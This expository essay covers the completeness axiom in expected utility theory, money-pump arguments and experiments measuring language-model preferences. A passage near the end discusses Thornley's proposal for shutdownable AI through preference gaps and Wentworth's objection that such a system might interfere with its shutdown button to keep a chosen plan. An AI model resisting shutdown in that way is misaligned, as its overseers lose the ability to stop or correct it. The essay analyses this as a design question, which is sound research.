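Sen and Weymark's case rests on the claim that expected utility theory is really ordinal, since any monotonic transformation of expected utility represents the same preferences over lotteries. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark considers two replies based on measurement theory. He concedes that the first, by John Broome and Mathias Risse, identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but denies that this gives a compelling ethical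 reason to treat the sizes of utilities as meaningful. The second, also by Broome, depends on adding judgements about strength of preference to the usual axioms.

Greaves suggests that the dispute is largely about words. People can agree which of two cubic packages is bigger, but they can't say whether a package "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide until they decide whether "twice as big" refers to side length, face area or volume. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was similarly indeterminate before the 1940s. People had a rough idea of which lives were better, but their use of the word didn't settle how much better. On this view, Harsanyi made the word more precise, as physicists did with "temperature" once they had thermometers, and then proved something about it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern drew the same comparison with temperature.

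This defence is weaker if there is another good way to fix the sizes. Greaves discusses three candidates:

- counting the smallest steps in happiness between two states, which assumes that well-being is happiness and that there are only finitely many steps between any two states
- using a physical quantity that turns out to determine happiness, such as how often certain neurons fire, if there is one
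- using additive structure in some other set of choices, as with the rewards and cars in the last section, if the parts of a life contribute to well-being independently

None of the alternatives to the sizes derived from lotteries is firmly established. But this doesn't show that those sizes measure well-being, and Greaves's argument allows other ways of making the word precise.

A utilitarian has a further reason to accept Harsanyi's interpretation. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) consider when a ranking of sure options can be extended to lotteries while meeting the theorem's conditions. If policy Z is policy X with Ann's and Ben's positions swapped, someone who ranks sure policies by total well-being prefers both X and Z to Y. By independence, they must also prefer an even chance of X or Z to Y. But that lottery gives Ann and Ben an average utility of 0.5 each, whereas Y gives them 0.6 each,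 so Y is better by the Pareto condition. The utilitarian must therefore give up one of Harsanyi's conditions or stop treating the square of each person's utility as their well-being.

A prioritarian who ranks policies by the sum of the square roots of well-being faces no such conflict, because that sum is the total of the von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. So the argument doesn't rule out Sen's view that social welfare may depend non-linearly on well-being. The dispute makes no difference to an agent choosing among lotteries for itself, since the cautious agent and the bolder one make the same choices. It matters when someone uses utilities inferred from gambles to decide how much one improvement is worth compared with another, or whose gain should count for more.

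## Does rationality require a preference between every pair?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem assumes that an agent's preferences are complete but doesn't justify this assumption. An agent that can't compare pepperoni with mushroom has no utility function, but many economists and philosophers don't regard this as a fault. The main argument against their view is that such an agent can make a series of trades and end up with something it likes less than what it started with.

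### The case for leaving some pairs open

Robert Aumann, whose 1962 paper developed expected utility theory without completeness, thought that several axioms of utility theory misdescribe real people. Completeness was the one he found "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint", as a standard for how people ought to choose. Some choices are so hypothetical that nobody will ever face them, and others are too complex to judge by intuition. In one of his examples, someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea. She prefers the lottery if the chances are reversed, but she won't name the exact chance at which her preference changes, and Aumann doubted that rationality required her to.

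Truman Bewley, in work first circulated in 1986, considered gaps in preferences that come from uncertain beliefs. Under his rule, as stated in Nakamura and Yanagita's *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025), a person with several probability distributions in mind judges one option at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every distribution. Suppose a bet pays 10 if a new medicine wins approval and loses 10 if it doesn't, and she thinks the chance of approval is between 40% and 60%. If her utility is the amount of money, the bet's expected utility ranges from −2 to 2, and so does that of the opposite bet, so she can't compare either with not betting. Bewley also assumed inertia: she keeps what she has unless a change is better under every distribution. She therefore refuses both bets, whereas someone with a single probability other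 than 50% would accept one of them.

We could complete her preferences with a more lenient rule, which counts one option as at least as good as another if at least one distribution supports that ranking. Nakamura and Yanagita credit this rule to Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper, and note that it isn't transitive. Under this rule, the bet is at least as good as a sure gain of 1, because it is worth 2 if the chance of approval is 60%. Not betting, which yields nothing, is at least as good as the bet, because the bet is worth −2 if the chance is 40%. If transitivity held, getting nothing would be at least as good as a sure gain of 1, which is false under every distribution. Treating her open pairs as ties therefore introduces an inconsistency.

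The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that gaps can also come from the values at stake. A career as a lawyer may be neither better nor worse than a career as a clarinettist, nor equally good. A person can then rationally choose either one. Raz also held that refusing some comparisons is part of valuing certain things. Someone who is ready to weigh a friendship against a sum of money may not be capable of friendship.

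Ruth Chang agrees that the two careers can be unequal without either being better, but she thinks they may still be comparable because they can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Parity is neither preference nor indifference, so it would still leave an arrow missing from a preference graph. John Broome explains such cases by vagueness, since "better than", like "bald", may lack a sharp boundary. All these views are about which career is better, so at most they explain why someone need not prefer either one. A person who thinks neither is better could still come to prefer one.

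A group's preferences can have gaps because its members disagree, even if each member's own preferences are complete, as in the pizza committee. Nishimura and Ok point out that the two most standard ways to combine the preferences of a board or a family are unanimity, which leaves some pairs unranked, and majority voting, which can produce cycles.

Dropping completeness also changes what counts as a mistake. *Incomplete preferences and rational framing effects* (2022) calls the axiom "normatively dubious" and links it to framing effects, in which different descriptions of the same options lead people to different choices. If a patient can't compare two treatments, one description may lead her to choose surgery and another to choose drugs, and neither choice contradicts her preferences.

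### Having to choose

One argument for completeness is that an agent always has to do something. The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. The owner will end up with one or the other, but she may pick arbitrarily. If adding a dollar to the egg wouldn't make her prefer it, then by the small-improvement test she isn't indifferent.

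Writers on AI safety have often made the stronger claim that certain theorems prove that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. Such a strategy is worse than some available alternative in at least one way the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley checked the theorems they usually cite and found none that proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments, about people who accept bets that are certain to lose money overall, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences.

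The remaining argument uses money pumps, which are sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Each one requires an assumption about how the agent chooses, as well as assumptions about its preferences.

### The money pump against cycles

The stamp collector from earlier prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and pays 10 cents for each of three trades: A for C, C for B, and B for A. She strictly prefers each trade to keeping what she has, but in the argument she never looks past the next trade. If she knows that exactly three offers are coming, she can reason backwards. She would accept the third trade, so accepting the second would leave her with A. She prefers C to A, so she would refuse the second trade and keep C. She therefore pays 10 cents for C, which she prefers to A even at that price, and makes no more trades.

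Johan Gustafsson and Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump in 2020 that works even on people who plan ahead. A simple pump of this kind gives the collector up to three choices, and she leaves with one stamp:

1. pay 10 cents for A, or go on
2. take B for nothing, or go on
3. take either A or C for nothing.

At the third choice she would take C. At the second she would therefore take B, which she prefers to C. So her first choice is in effect between getting B and paying 10 cents for A, and she pays. She could have had A for nothing by going on twice and then choosing A over C, but that would have gone against a strict preference. This pump assumes that she always acts on her strict preferences and expects to do so later.

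She could escape by planning to take the free A and sticking to the plan. Levy (2014), in *Money Pumps, Synchronic and Diachronic*, discusses objections like this, which show how someone can avoid exploitation without removing the irrationality behind it. He argues that similar objections apply to a newer money pump in which the trades happen simultaneously. If cyclic preferences are irrational, they are presumably irrational even when nobody is around to exploit the person who has them.

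### The money pump against incompleteness

Thornley attributes the pump against incompleteness to Chang, who suggested it in 1997. Suppose an agent holds a mushroom pizza with a free drink. It prefers this to a mushroom pizza without a drink, but it can't compare either of them with pepperoni. It can make two trades:

1. swap the mushroom pizza and drink for pepperoni
2. swap pepperoni for a mushroom pizza without a drink.

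Neither swap goes against the agent's preferences, but if it makes both, it loses the drink and gains nothing. If it tosses a coin for each swap, it has a one in four chance of making both.

The stamp collector's preferences lead her to make every trade, but this agent's preferences merely allow both swaps. The argument must instead assume that the agent may choose any option that isn't worse than another that is still available, whatever it has already turned down.

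Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) supports this assumption with decision-tree separability, the principle that what an agent may rationally do at some point depends only on what can still happen from there. Someone who starts with pepperoni may swap it for a plain mushroom pizza, so the agent that gave up a drink to get the pepperoni may do the same. Rationality would then allow every step towards a result worse than the starting point. Gustafsson concludes that the preferences are at fault and that rationality requires completeness.

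Thornley rejects the assumption. He suggests that an agent follow a policy of never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has turned down. Once the agent has given up the mushroom pizza with the drink, it keeps the pepperoni rather than trade it for plain mushroom. It doesn't prefer plain mushroom to pepperoni, so following the policy doesn't go against any of its preferences. Thornley proves that following the policy never goes against the agent's preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backwards.

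The policy applies only after the agent has given up the drink. An agent that starts with pepperoni can still swap it for plain mushroom, so the policy is not the same as a preference for pepperoni over plain mushroom. We could include this history in the outcomes, as we did with the traveller's route to New York, and say that the agent prefers pepperoni to "mushroom after giving up a drink". Pepperoni and the original mushroom pizza would still be incomparable.

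Separability is attractive because an agent who follows it ignores sunk costs. But an agent needs some basis for choosing between incomparable options, and the options it has already turned down seem at least as good a basis as a coin flip. The collector, by contrast, can get her free stamp only by choosing against a strict preference. The pump argument against incompleteness is therefore weaker than the one against cycles.

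Thornley notes that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, so they don't apply to an agent with incomplete preferences.

### Keeping what you have, or signing a contract

In 2019, John Wentworth proposed a simpler way to avoid the loss. His agent accepts a swap only if it prefers what it would get to what it has, much like Bewley's person with inertia. It refuses to swap the mushroom pizza and drink for pepperoni, so it keeps the drink. No series of swaps can leave it worse off, because each swap it accepts is an improvement.

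But an agent that follows this rule can miss gains. Suppose the agent starts with a mushroom pizza and can swap it for pepperoni, then swap the pepperoni for a mushroom pizza with a drink. It refuses the first swap, so it never gets the drink.

Wentworth and David Lorell relied on missed gains like this one when they withdrew the 2019 view. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John and David share a pizza and must agree to every swap. They agree that plain cheese is worst and sausage is best, but disagree about the toppings in between.

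| | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| David's utility | 1 | 2 | 3 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Making both swaps would take them from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. They can gain by signing a contract in which each gives up some vetoes. Suppose that on 30 evenings they have mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on 60 evenings they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni.

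| Vetoes | Mushroom evenings | Anchovy evenings | Pepperoni evenings | John's total | David's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep all | 30 | 60 | 0 | 120 | 210 |
| John gives up all, David half | 0 | 60 | 30 | 150 | 240 |
| Both give up all | 0 | 30 | 60 | 210 | 210 |

If both give up all their vetoes, David gains nothing. Wentworth and Lorell therefore randomize which vetoes each person gives up, with probabilities that keep anchovy as common as before. The contract's only effect is then to replace mushroom evenings with pepperoni evenings.

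Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is possible whenever some outcome is incomparable to two others and one of those two is better than the other. They call such preferences strongly incomplete. They argue that other incomplete preferences are equivalent in practice to having a utility function, because we can treat every incomparable pair as a tie. The preferences over the original four pizzas are not strongly incomplete, since only one pair is incomparable, but adding a mushroom pizza with a drink makes them so. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with strongly incomplete preferences has a reason to commit itself to a completion.

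Wentworth and Lorell present this as an informal argument and list several problems with it. The members have the same expectations about future offers, though real people might not. The members are also short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this combination could still make sense if a designer, or evolution, shaped the preferences in advance.

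There is also a question about how to compare gambles when preferences are incomplete. Pick one of the 90 evenings at random. The contract never replaces mushroom with pepperoni directly. It replaces mushroom with anchovy on some evenings and anchovy with pepperoni on others, and the committee can't compare either pair. Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, discuss two principles that conflict in cases like this:

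- Statewise maximality: an agent need not disprefer a gamble that is guaranteed not to result in an outcome it disprefers.
- Stochastic dominance: an agent must prefer a gamble that gives it the same chances of outcomes it prefers.

The first principle allows John and David to refuse the contract, while the second requires them to prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson argue for stochastic dominance, which supports Wentworth and Lorell on this point. But stochastic dominance shows only that the contract is better than keeping every veto. The members might do just as well by planning ahead, without first completing their preferences.

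### Planning ahead with incomplete preferences

Thornley's reply to the retraction was that it depends on one short-sighted choice rule, under which an agent considers only the next swap and keeps what it has unless the swap is an improvement. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, developed this reply formally with a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. The agent compares whole plans instead of single swaps, in two steps:

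1. It discards every plan that is worse than another available plan, and then any plan it considers exactly as good as a discarded one.
2. Of the plans that remain, it may follow any that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point.

In the sequence where the agent could lose its drink, it has three plans: keep the mushroom pizza and drink, swap once for pepperoni, or swap twice and end up with plain mushroom. It discards the third plan because plain mushroom is worse than mushroom with the drink. If it swaps once, it then has to choose between pepperoni and plain mushroom, which it can't compare. The second step rules out plain mushroom, because swapping twice was worse than keeping the drink.

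The table shows the possible outcomes of following each rule in both sequences. M is a mushroom pizza, M+ is a mushroom pizza with a drink, and P is pepperoni.

| Rule | Start with M+, then P, then M | Start with M, then P, then M+ |
|---|---|---|
| Keep what you have unless a swap is better | M+ | M |
| Choose anything not worse, one step at a time | M+, P or M | M, P or M+ |
| Thornley's policy alone | M+ or P | M, P or M+ |
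| Petersen's rule | M+ or P | P or M+ |
| Follow a completion and plan ahead | M+ or P | P or M+ |

Thornley's policy prevents losses, but an agent that follows only this policy can still miss a gain. If the agent starts with M and keeps it, the policy doesn't apply because the agent hasn't previously turned anything down. Petersen's rule excludes keeping M because a plan that leads to M+ is available from the start.

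Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. He proves that agents using his rule are invulnerable as long as their preferences contain no cycles, even if they are neither complete nor transitive. The result covers agents that choose a new plan at every step, agents that reason backwards and agents that stick to their first plan. It also covers chance events, though for agents that replan, he assumes that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what they plan to do after it.

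Wentworth objected that Thornley's counterexamples used small decision trees, and so assumed that many other trades would never come up. Petersen answers that his own proofs don't depend on how large or complex the tree is. So incomplete preferences don't by themselves lead to dominated strategies. An agent follows a dominated strategy only if it uses a poor rule for choosing between incomparable options, and it can adopt a better rule without adding any preferences.

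### Does the agent end up with a completion?

The last two rows of the table are identical, and Wentworth thinks this reveals a problem. Commenting on Petersen's work, he says the agent effectively picks a completion at the start and acts on it from then on. Petersen replies by distinguishing what an agent may do, what it must do and what it actually does. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't infer that it preferred hay.

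Another of Petersen's examples helps show what each side gets right. On the first evening, an agent chooses between M and P+ (pepperoni with a drink). On the second evening, it chooses between M+ and P. It cares only about what it gets over the two evenings, not the order, and it can't compare any mushroom pizza with any pepperoni pizza.

| First evening | Second evening | Does Petersen's rule allow it? | A completion that would choose it, best first |
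|---|---|---|---|
| M | M+ | Yes | M+, M, P+, P |
| P+ | P | Yes | P+, P, M+, M |
| P+ | M+ | Yes | P+, M+, P, M |
| M | P | No | None |

The rule excludes M followed by P because the agent could have had one pizza of each kind, each with a drink. No completion would choose M followed by P either. A completion that did would have to rank M at least as high as P+, and P at least as high as M+, which creates a cycle because each pizza is better with a drink.

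The plans that Petersen's rule allows here are exactly those that some completion would choose, because if nothing on a finite menu is better than a particular outcome, some completion puts that outcome first. The same can be true of gambles. For example, if we count John's utility once and David's twice, the contract in which David gives up half his vetoes has a total of 630, and no other way of giving up vetoes has a higher total.

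Wentworth is therefore right that one planned course of action can look as if it was chosen by an agent with complete preferences, but this doesn't show that the agent has them. Before the agent chooses, its preferences allow three of the four plans, and each fits a different completion. Another agent with the same preference graph could choose a different plan, so predicting its choice from any one completion might give the wrong answer.

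Choices made separately can even be inconsistent with every completion. Suppose the agent picks P from a menu of M+, M and P, and on another occasion picks M+ from a menu of M+, P and P+. A completion would have to rank P at least as high as M+, and M+ at least as high as P+, even though P+ is better than P. If the agent had planned both choices together, it could have taken M+ first and P+ second, and had an extra drink. An agent will behave more as if it had a completion when it covers more of its choices with a single plan.

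Another worry is that the agent's options might gradually shrink as it meets new choices, which Petersen calls trammelling. Suppose it turns down M+ for P and then gets an unexpected offer to swap P for M. It has to refuse, because M is worse than the M+ it gave up, so it now reliably chooses P over M even though the two are incomparable. Petersen proves that this can't happen if later choices involve only outcomes the agent already knew about. If new outcomes appear, trammelling is possible but limited. When outcomes fall into groups that are comparable within themselves but not with each other, as mushroom and pepperoni pizzas do here, the choice between the best outcomes of each group stays open. These proofs don't cover chance events, and for an agent that knows its decision tree, Petersen gives a conceptual argument rather than a theorem.

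How much this matters depends on why we want the agent to have preference gaps. Thornley has proposed using them to design AI systems that people can shut down. Such a system would have no preference between outcomes in which someone presses a shutdown button at different times, so it would have no reason to use resources to influence when the button is pressed. Wentworth argues that whether people can shut the system down depends on how it behaves once it has a plan. If it has chosen a plan in which nobody presses the button, it might try to stop people from pressing it.

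Another commenter makes a similar point with a sequence like the one from M to P to M+. An agent that plans ahead has to accept P first, even though it can't compare P with M, because it would miss the drink if it kept M. Similarly, a system might interfere with its shutdown button as a step towards a better outcome of the kind it started with. Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make a system safe to shut down. Thornley's proposal includes further conditions on how the system chooses under uncertainty, and Petersen had not yet worked out how an agent that met them all would behave.

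## Do people and language models have complete preferences?

Gaps in someone's preferences are hard to observe because most ways of asking about preferences fill them in. In a forced choice, the agent must name one of two options, so the record has an arrow for every pair we ask about. An agent that can't compare pepperoni with mushroom still has to name one, and its answer looks the same as a real preference.

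Repeating a question helps only a little in telling whether an agent's preferences are complete, because its answers may vary if it can't compare the options, if it is indifferent between them, or if it slightly prefers one but sometimes makes mistakes.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes how incomplete preferences affect people who help to train AI systems. Developers often show a person two answers from a language model and ask which is better. They use many such judgements to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. If the person finds the two answers incomparable, she can't say so, and she may pick at random and reverse her choice when she sees the same pair again. Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then look irrational to a system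 that assumes her preferences are complete.

### Letting people decline to choose

Some economists have avoided this problem by letting people put off choosing. In 2006, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer offered people choices between a lottery and a sure amount of money, which they could postpone at a small cost. Someone who prefers one option should take it, and someone who is indifferent can take either and avoid the cost. People postponed often enough for Danan and Ziegelmeyer to conclude that preferences were significantly incomplete. But a person with complete preferences might also pay to wait if she expects her tastes to change.

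Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl published an experiment in 2019 that works like the small-improvement test. People chose between a bet with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or left the choice to chance. If better odds are always preferable, someone with complete preferences should be indifferent at no more than one level of the known odds. Many people left the choice to chance at several levels. They may have been unable to compare the bets, or they may have liked randomising, since a coin toss can hedge against unknown odds.

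Miguel Costa-Gomes and three co-authors reported two experiments with real goods in 2022. Some people had to choose, while others could pay a small cost to defer. When people who could defer did choose, they were generally more consistent than people who had to choose. We would expect this if some of the inconsistency in forced choices comes from people who have no preference.

Kirby Nielsen and Luca Rigotti let people say that they could not rank two monetary gambles. About 40% of people said this at least once, but infrequently. The results were similar when the gambles had known probabilities, so incomplete preferences seem to come more from uncertain tastes than from uncertain beliefs. People showed more inconsistencies and reversals when they had to choose.

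Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that many people have gaps in their preferences, even for simple gambles and consumer goods. They also suggest that some of the intransitive answers to Osborne and Rubinstein's questionnaire about holiday packages came from people who had no preference to report.

### Why a language model always gives an answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. If we ask it to answer "A" or "B", both letters have some probability whatever the options are, and the two probabilities are rarely equal. So we would get an arrow in the preference graph even between two options that made no sense.

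Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. They measured completeness as the probability that a model's answer is one of the letters labelling the options. A model that always answered "A" regardless of the investments would get a perfect score. The measure shows whether a model follows the instructions, which it must do before we can study its preferences, but not whether it has a preference between the options.

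### Five hundred outcomes

*Utility Engineering* used forced choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which range from receiving a kayak to a 10% fall in global poverty. In each question, the researchers described two outcomes, asked "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?", and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. For most experiments, they asked each question ten times and presented each pair in both orders. They tested 18 open models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

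The researchers asked about only some of the possible pairs. They started with randomly chosen pairs, estimated a utility for each outcome, and then asked about pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few questions. In an optional last step, they could use the estimates to fill in pairs they had never asked about if the answer seemed clear enough, so some arrows in a graph completed this way are predictions.

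The estimates come from a version of Thurstone's model in which each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and its own spread σ(x). The spread is the standard deviation of the outcome's utility from one choice to the next. The model assumes that

the probability of choosing x over y = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)).

These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also gave more consistent answers when the same comparison came up in different forms, and their answers contained fewer cycles. For the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three sampled outcomes was below 1%.

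The result on cycles is good evidence of transitivity, since a quarter of all triples would be cycles if the arrows pointed at random. It doesn't show that a utility function fits exactly, because 500 outcomes make about 20.7 million triples, and 1% of those would be about 207,000 cycles. It also isn't evidence of completeness, because an agent with many incomparable pairs would never produce a cycle if it answered every question using the same complete ordering that extends its preferences.

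*Utility Engineering* uses a model's average confidence as a proxy for completeness. Average confidence is higher when the model keeps picking the same outcome from a pair. This proxy can overstate or understate how complete the model's preferences are.

| What lies behind the answers | Is the pair compared? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A clear preference | Yes | High |
| Indifference, with a random pick | Yes | Low |
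| Incomparability, with a random pick | No | Low |
| Incomparability, with a fixed habit | No | High |

The second and third rows look the same in the data, but only the third is a gap in preferences. An agent that considered all 500 outcomes equally good would have complete preferences and the lowest possible confidence. The habit in the last row might be to pick whichever outcome mentions money. So the rise in confidence shows that larger models answer more decisively, but they could have either more or fewer gaps in their preferences.

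### Always answering "A"

Models sometimes give the same letter in whichever order the outcomes appear. In a sample of low-confidence pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". *Utility Engineering* argues that this is how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick a letter. For example, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,000 and a car. It picked the money in both orders when the amount was $10,000, and the car in both when it was $1,000.

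If a model always answers "A", averaging over the two orders in which the outcomes can be listed gives each outcome 50%. The researchers found that utilities estimated with this averaging predicted other choices much better than utilities estimated without it. This supports the view that a constant "A" is not a preference for whichever outcome comes first.

An average of 50% across the two orders doesn't show that the model is indifferent, because two incomparable outcomes could also produce it. The small-improvement test could help distinguish the two cases. Suppose GPT-4o always prefers $3,100 to $3,000, but still answers "A" in both orders when choosing between $3,100 and the car. That would be evidence against indifference, because a model with transitive preferences that was indifferent between $3,000 and the car would choose the $3,100. The amounts in the published example are too far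 apart for this test. The model has a preference at $1,000 and at $10,000, but a wide range of amounts in between could be incomparable with the car.

A more basic objection from critics is that if an option's position often affects the answer more than its content does, the questions may be measuring habits of answering, or very weak preferences. Buchanan and Foster's results offer some support for a milder view. Moving an option on the menu could change the value a model attached to it, but the order of the options stayed relatively stable, and the effect showed up in choices only when options were nearly tied. However, the options were investments that differed in only two numbers, and rankings may be less stable for outcomes that are harder to compare.

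Another objection is that models may not understand the question as the researchers intended. The question presents the outcomes as two observations about the world, without specifying that choosing one rules out the other. *Utility Engineering* estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist life. A critic who reran the experiment got a ratio of 5.9 with the original wording, and 1.4 after adding to each option that the people in the other option would die.

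A defender of the results can reply that the two wordings describe different states of the world, so they may have different utilities. This fits the rule that an outcome must include everything that matters to the agent, but it also means that the original descriptions left out something important. If a model reads "people are saved" as news, its answer depends on what it infers about everyone else.

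The researchers also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting in a particular museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time, so the utilities predict some open-ended answers as well as choices between two options. Critics reply that these questions are still hypothetical, so they don't show what a model would do if its choice had consequences.

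### Testing for a single ranking

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether one ranking with random noise can explain a model's choices. They gave seven openly available models four tasks:

- judging which of two jokes is funnier
- choosing which of two people a runaway car should hit
- judging which of two US cities has more people
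- judging which of two radioactive isotopes has the longer half-life.

Each task has 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs, with four wordings of each question and the items in both orders. Suppose a model picks x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time. If the choices come from one ranking and every item has the same kind of noise, the model should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models' choices fell short of it and compared this with the shortfall that chance alone would produce under a single ranking.

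They rejected the single ranking for nearly every combination of model and task. The choices remained significantly intransitive within one wording and one order at a time, so differences in presentation can't fully explain the intransitivity.

Chawla and colleagues cite *Utility Engineering* as the most direct example of the approach they are criticising. But their condition assumes that the noise is the same for every item, and *Utility Engineering* lets it differ. Suppose outcomes X, Y and Z have average utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, and spreads of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. Its formula gives:

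| Choice | Probability |
|---|---|
| X over Y | 99.98% |
| Y over Z | 54.0% |
| X over Z | 57.9% |

The condition requires X to beat Z at least 99.98% of the time. The model in *Utility Engineering* can therefore violate it, even though that model has a single ranking by average utility. So the test rejects the Bradley–Terry model and the equal-variance version of Thurstone's model, but not the model in *Utility Engineering*.

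A cycle of majority choices would contradict all three models. In *Utility Engineering*'s formula, x beats y more than half the time exactly when x has the higher average utility, whatever the spreads are. Chawla and colleagues give an example of such a cycle from GPT-OSS 20B. When asked whom a car should hit, it picked a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. But 50 items make 19,600 triples, and sampling noise could produce some cycles among near-ties. Chawla and colleagues' main test doesn't measure whether cycles are more common than expected by chance.

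### Noise or a missing preference?

The figures for X, Y and Z could also come from incomplete preferences. X is almost always chosen over Y, but Z is chosen about half the time against either. An agent might prefer a mushroom pizza with a drink to one without, and be unable to compare either with pepperoni. If it tosses a coin whenever it can't compare two options, its choices will look much the same, with pepperoni in the place of Z. Its choices violate the condition even though its preferences are transitive, because some preferences are missing. Chawla and colleagues' results may therefore reflect some real gaps in preferences, but they don't specifically support that explanation.

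We can separate incomparability from noise by adding a fourth option, pepperoni with a drink. Suppose an agent picks either topping with a drink over the same topping without one 99% of the time, but tosses a coin between any mushroom pizza and any pepperoni pizza. No choice of averages and spreads in *Utility Engineering*'s model can reproduce this. If each drink makes a pizza win 99% of the time, the model implies that at least one of these must be true:

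- mushroom with a drink beats plain pepperoni at least 95% of the time
- pepperoni with a drink beats plain mushroom at least 95% of the time.

To see why, we can call √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) the noise in a comparison of x and y. A 99% chance of winning requires a lead in average utility of about 2.33 times the noise. The two leads in the list above have the same total as the two leads from adding a drink to each pizza, and their comparisons have at most √2 times the total noise. At least one lead on the list must therefore be 2.33/√2 (about 1.645) times its noise or more, which corresponds to a chance of winning of at least 95%.

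This pattern would still not prove that the pizzas are incomparable. An agent would make nearly the same choices if it switched at random between two rankings, one with both mushroom pizzas on top and the other with both pepperoni pizzas on top.

### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind. In their account, a language model first draws one of several rankings at random, then either tosses a fair coin or chooses according to that ranking with Bradley–Terry noise. This account often predicted new choices better than a single ranking did.

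The effective number of rankings is 2 if a model uses two rankings equally often and closer to 1 if it mostly uses one. For the choices about the runaway car, estimates for models ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. The estimate for people was 2.57, but it combined answers from many people, who may each have had a single ranking.

These rankings may not be different sets of values. The method also gave an effective number of 4.86 for one model's answers about city populations, which have only one correct order, so those rankings may come from different ways of guessing. In tests on simulated data, the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five, so the highest estimates are the least reliable. In eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, the effective number was 1.00. Since the single ranking with equal noise failed almost everywhere,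 something other than multiple rankings must explain at least some of the violations, possibly noise that differs between items.

If a model has several rankings, whether its preferences are complete depends on what we count as its preference. If it prefers x to y only when all its rankings put x above y, its preferences are incomplete, like those of the pizza committee. If its preference is whichever ranking it drew for a given answer, its preferences are complete each time but change between answers. We can't determine from choice frequencies alone which description is better.

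### Rankings that change with the order of the options

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation breaks one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness or care for people's physical well-being, which makes 21 pairs of principles. The researchers used six sets of situations, from more to less severe, and presented each set in two orders. With five models, this gave 60 choice sets of 21 pairs each.

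They read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" directly from each model instead of sampling answers repeatedly, so sampling noise can't explain the results. They applied three standards to each choice set.

| Standard | Choice sets that met it |
|---|---|
| One ranking, with every pair going its way at least 50% of the time | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, with every pair going its way at least 90% of the time | 8 of 60 |
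| Some mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

The first result is much better than chance, since 21 arrows pointed at random would form a ranking only 0.24% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, meeting the first standard in ten of its 12 sets and accounting for six of the eight sets that met the second.

A choice set can meet the first standard but not the third. Suppose a model always picks x over y and y over z, but picks x over z only half the time. A single ranking fits at the 50% standard, but no mixture fits, because every ranking in the mixture would have to put x above y and y above z, and so x above z. Conversely, if the model picks x over y, y over z, and z over x 60% of the time each, a mixture fits but no single ranking does.

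None of the three standards tests completeness. A model that gave every answer a probability of 50% would meet the first and third but fail the second, whether it was indifferent between all the situations or unable to compare any of them. Wasson and colleagues present their study as a test of transitivity.

Reversing the order of the situations changed the ranking, or the way the choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, physical harm moved from the worst violation in Grok's ranking to the second least bad. The count also includes small changes, since one reversed pair is enough to change a ranking of seven principles. GPT-5.2, the most decisive model, gave the same result in both orders in three of its six cases. That fits *Utility Engineering*'s claim that order matters most when a model has no strong preference. But a few broken ties don't easily explain a change as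 large as Grok's, unless Grok had little preference between most of the principles.

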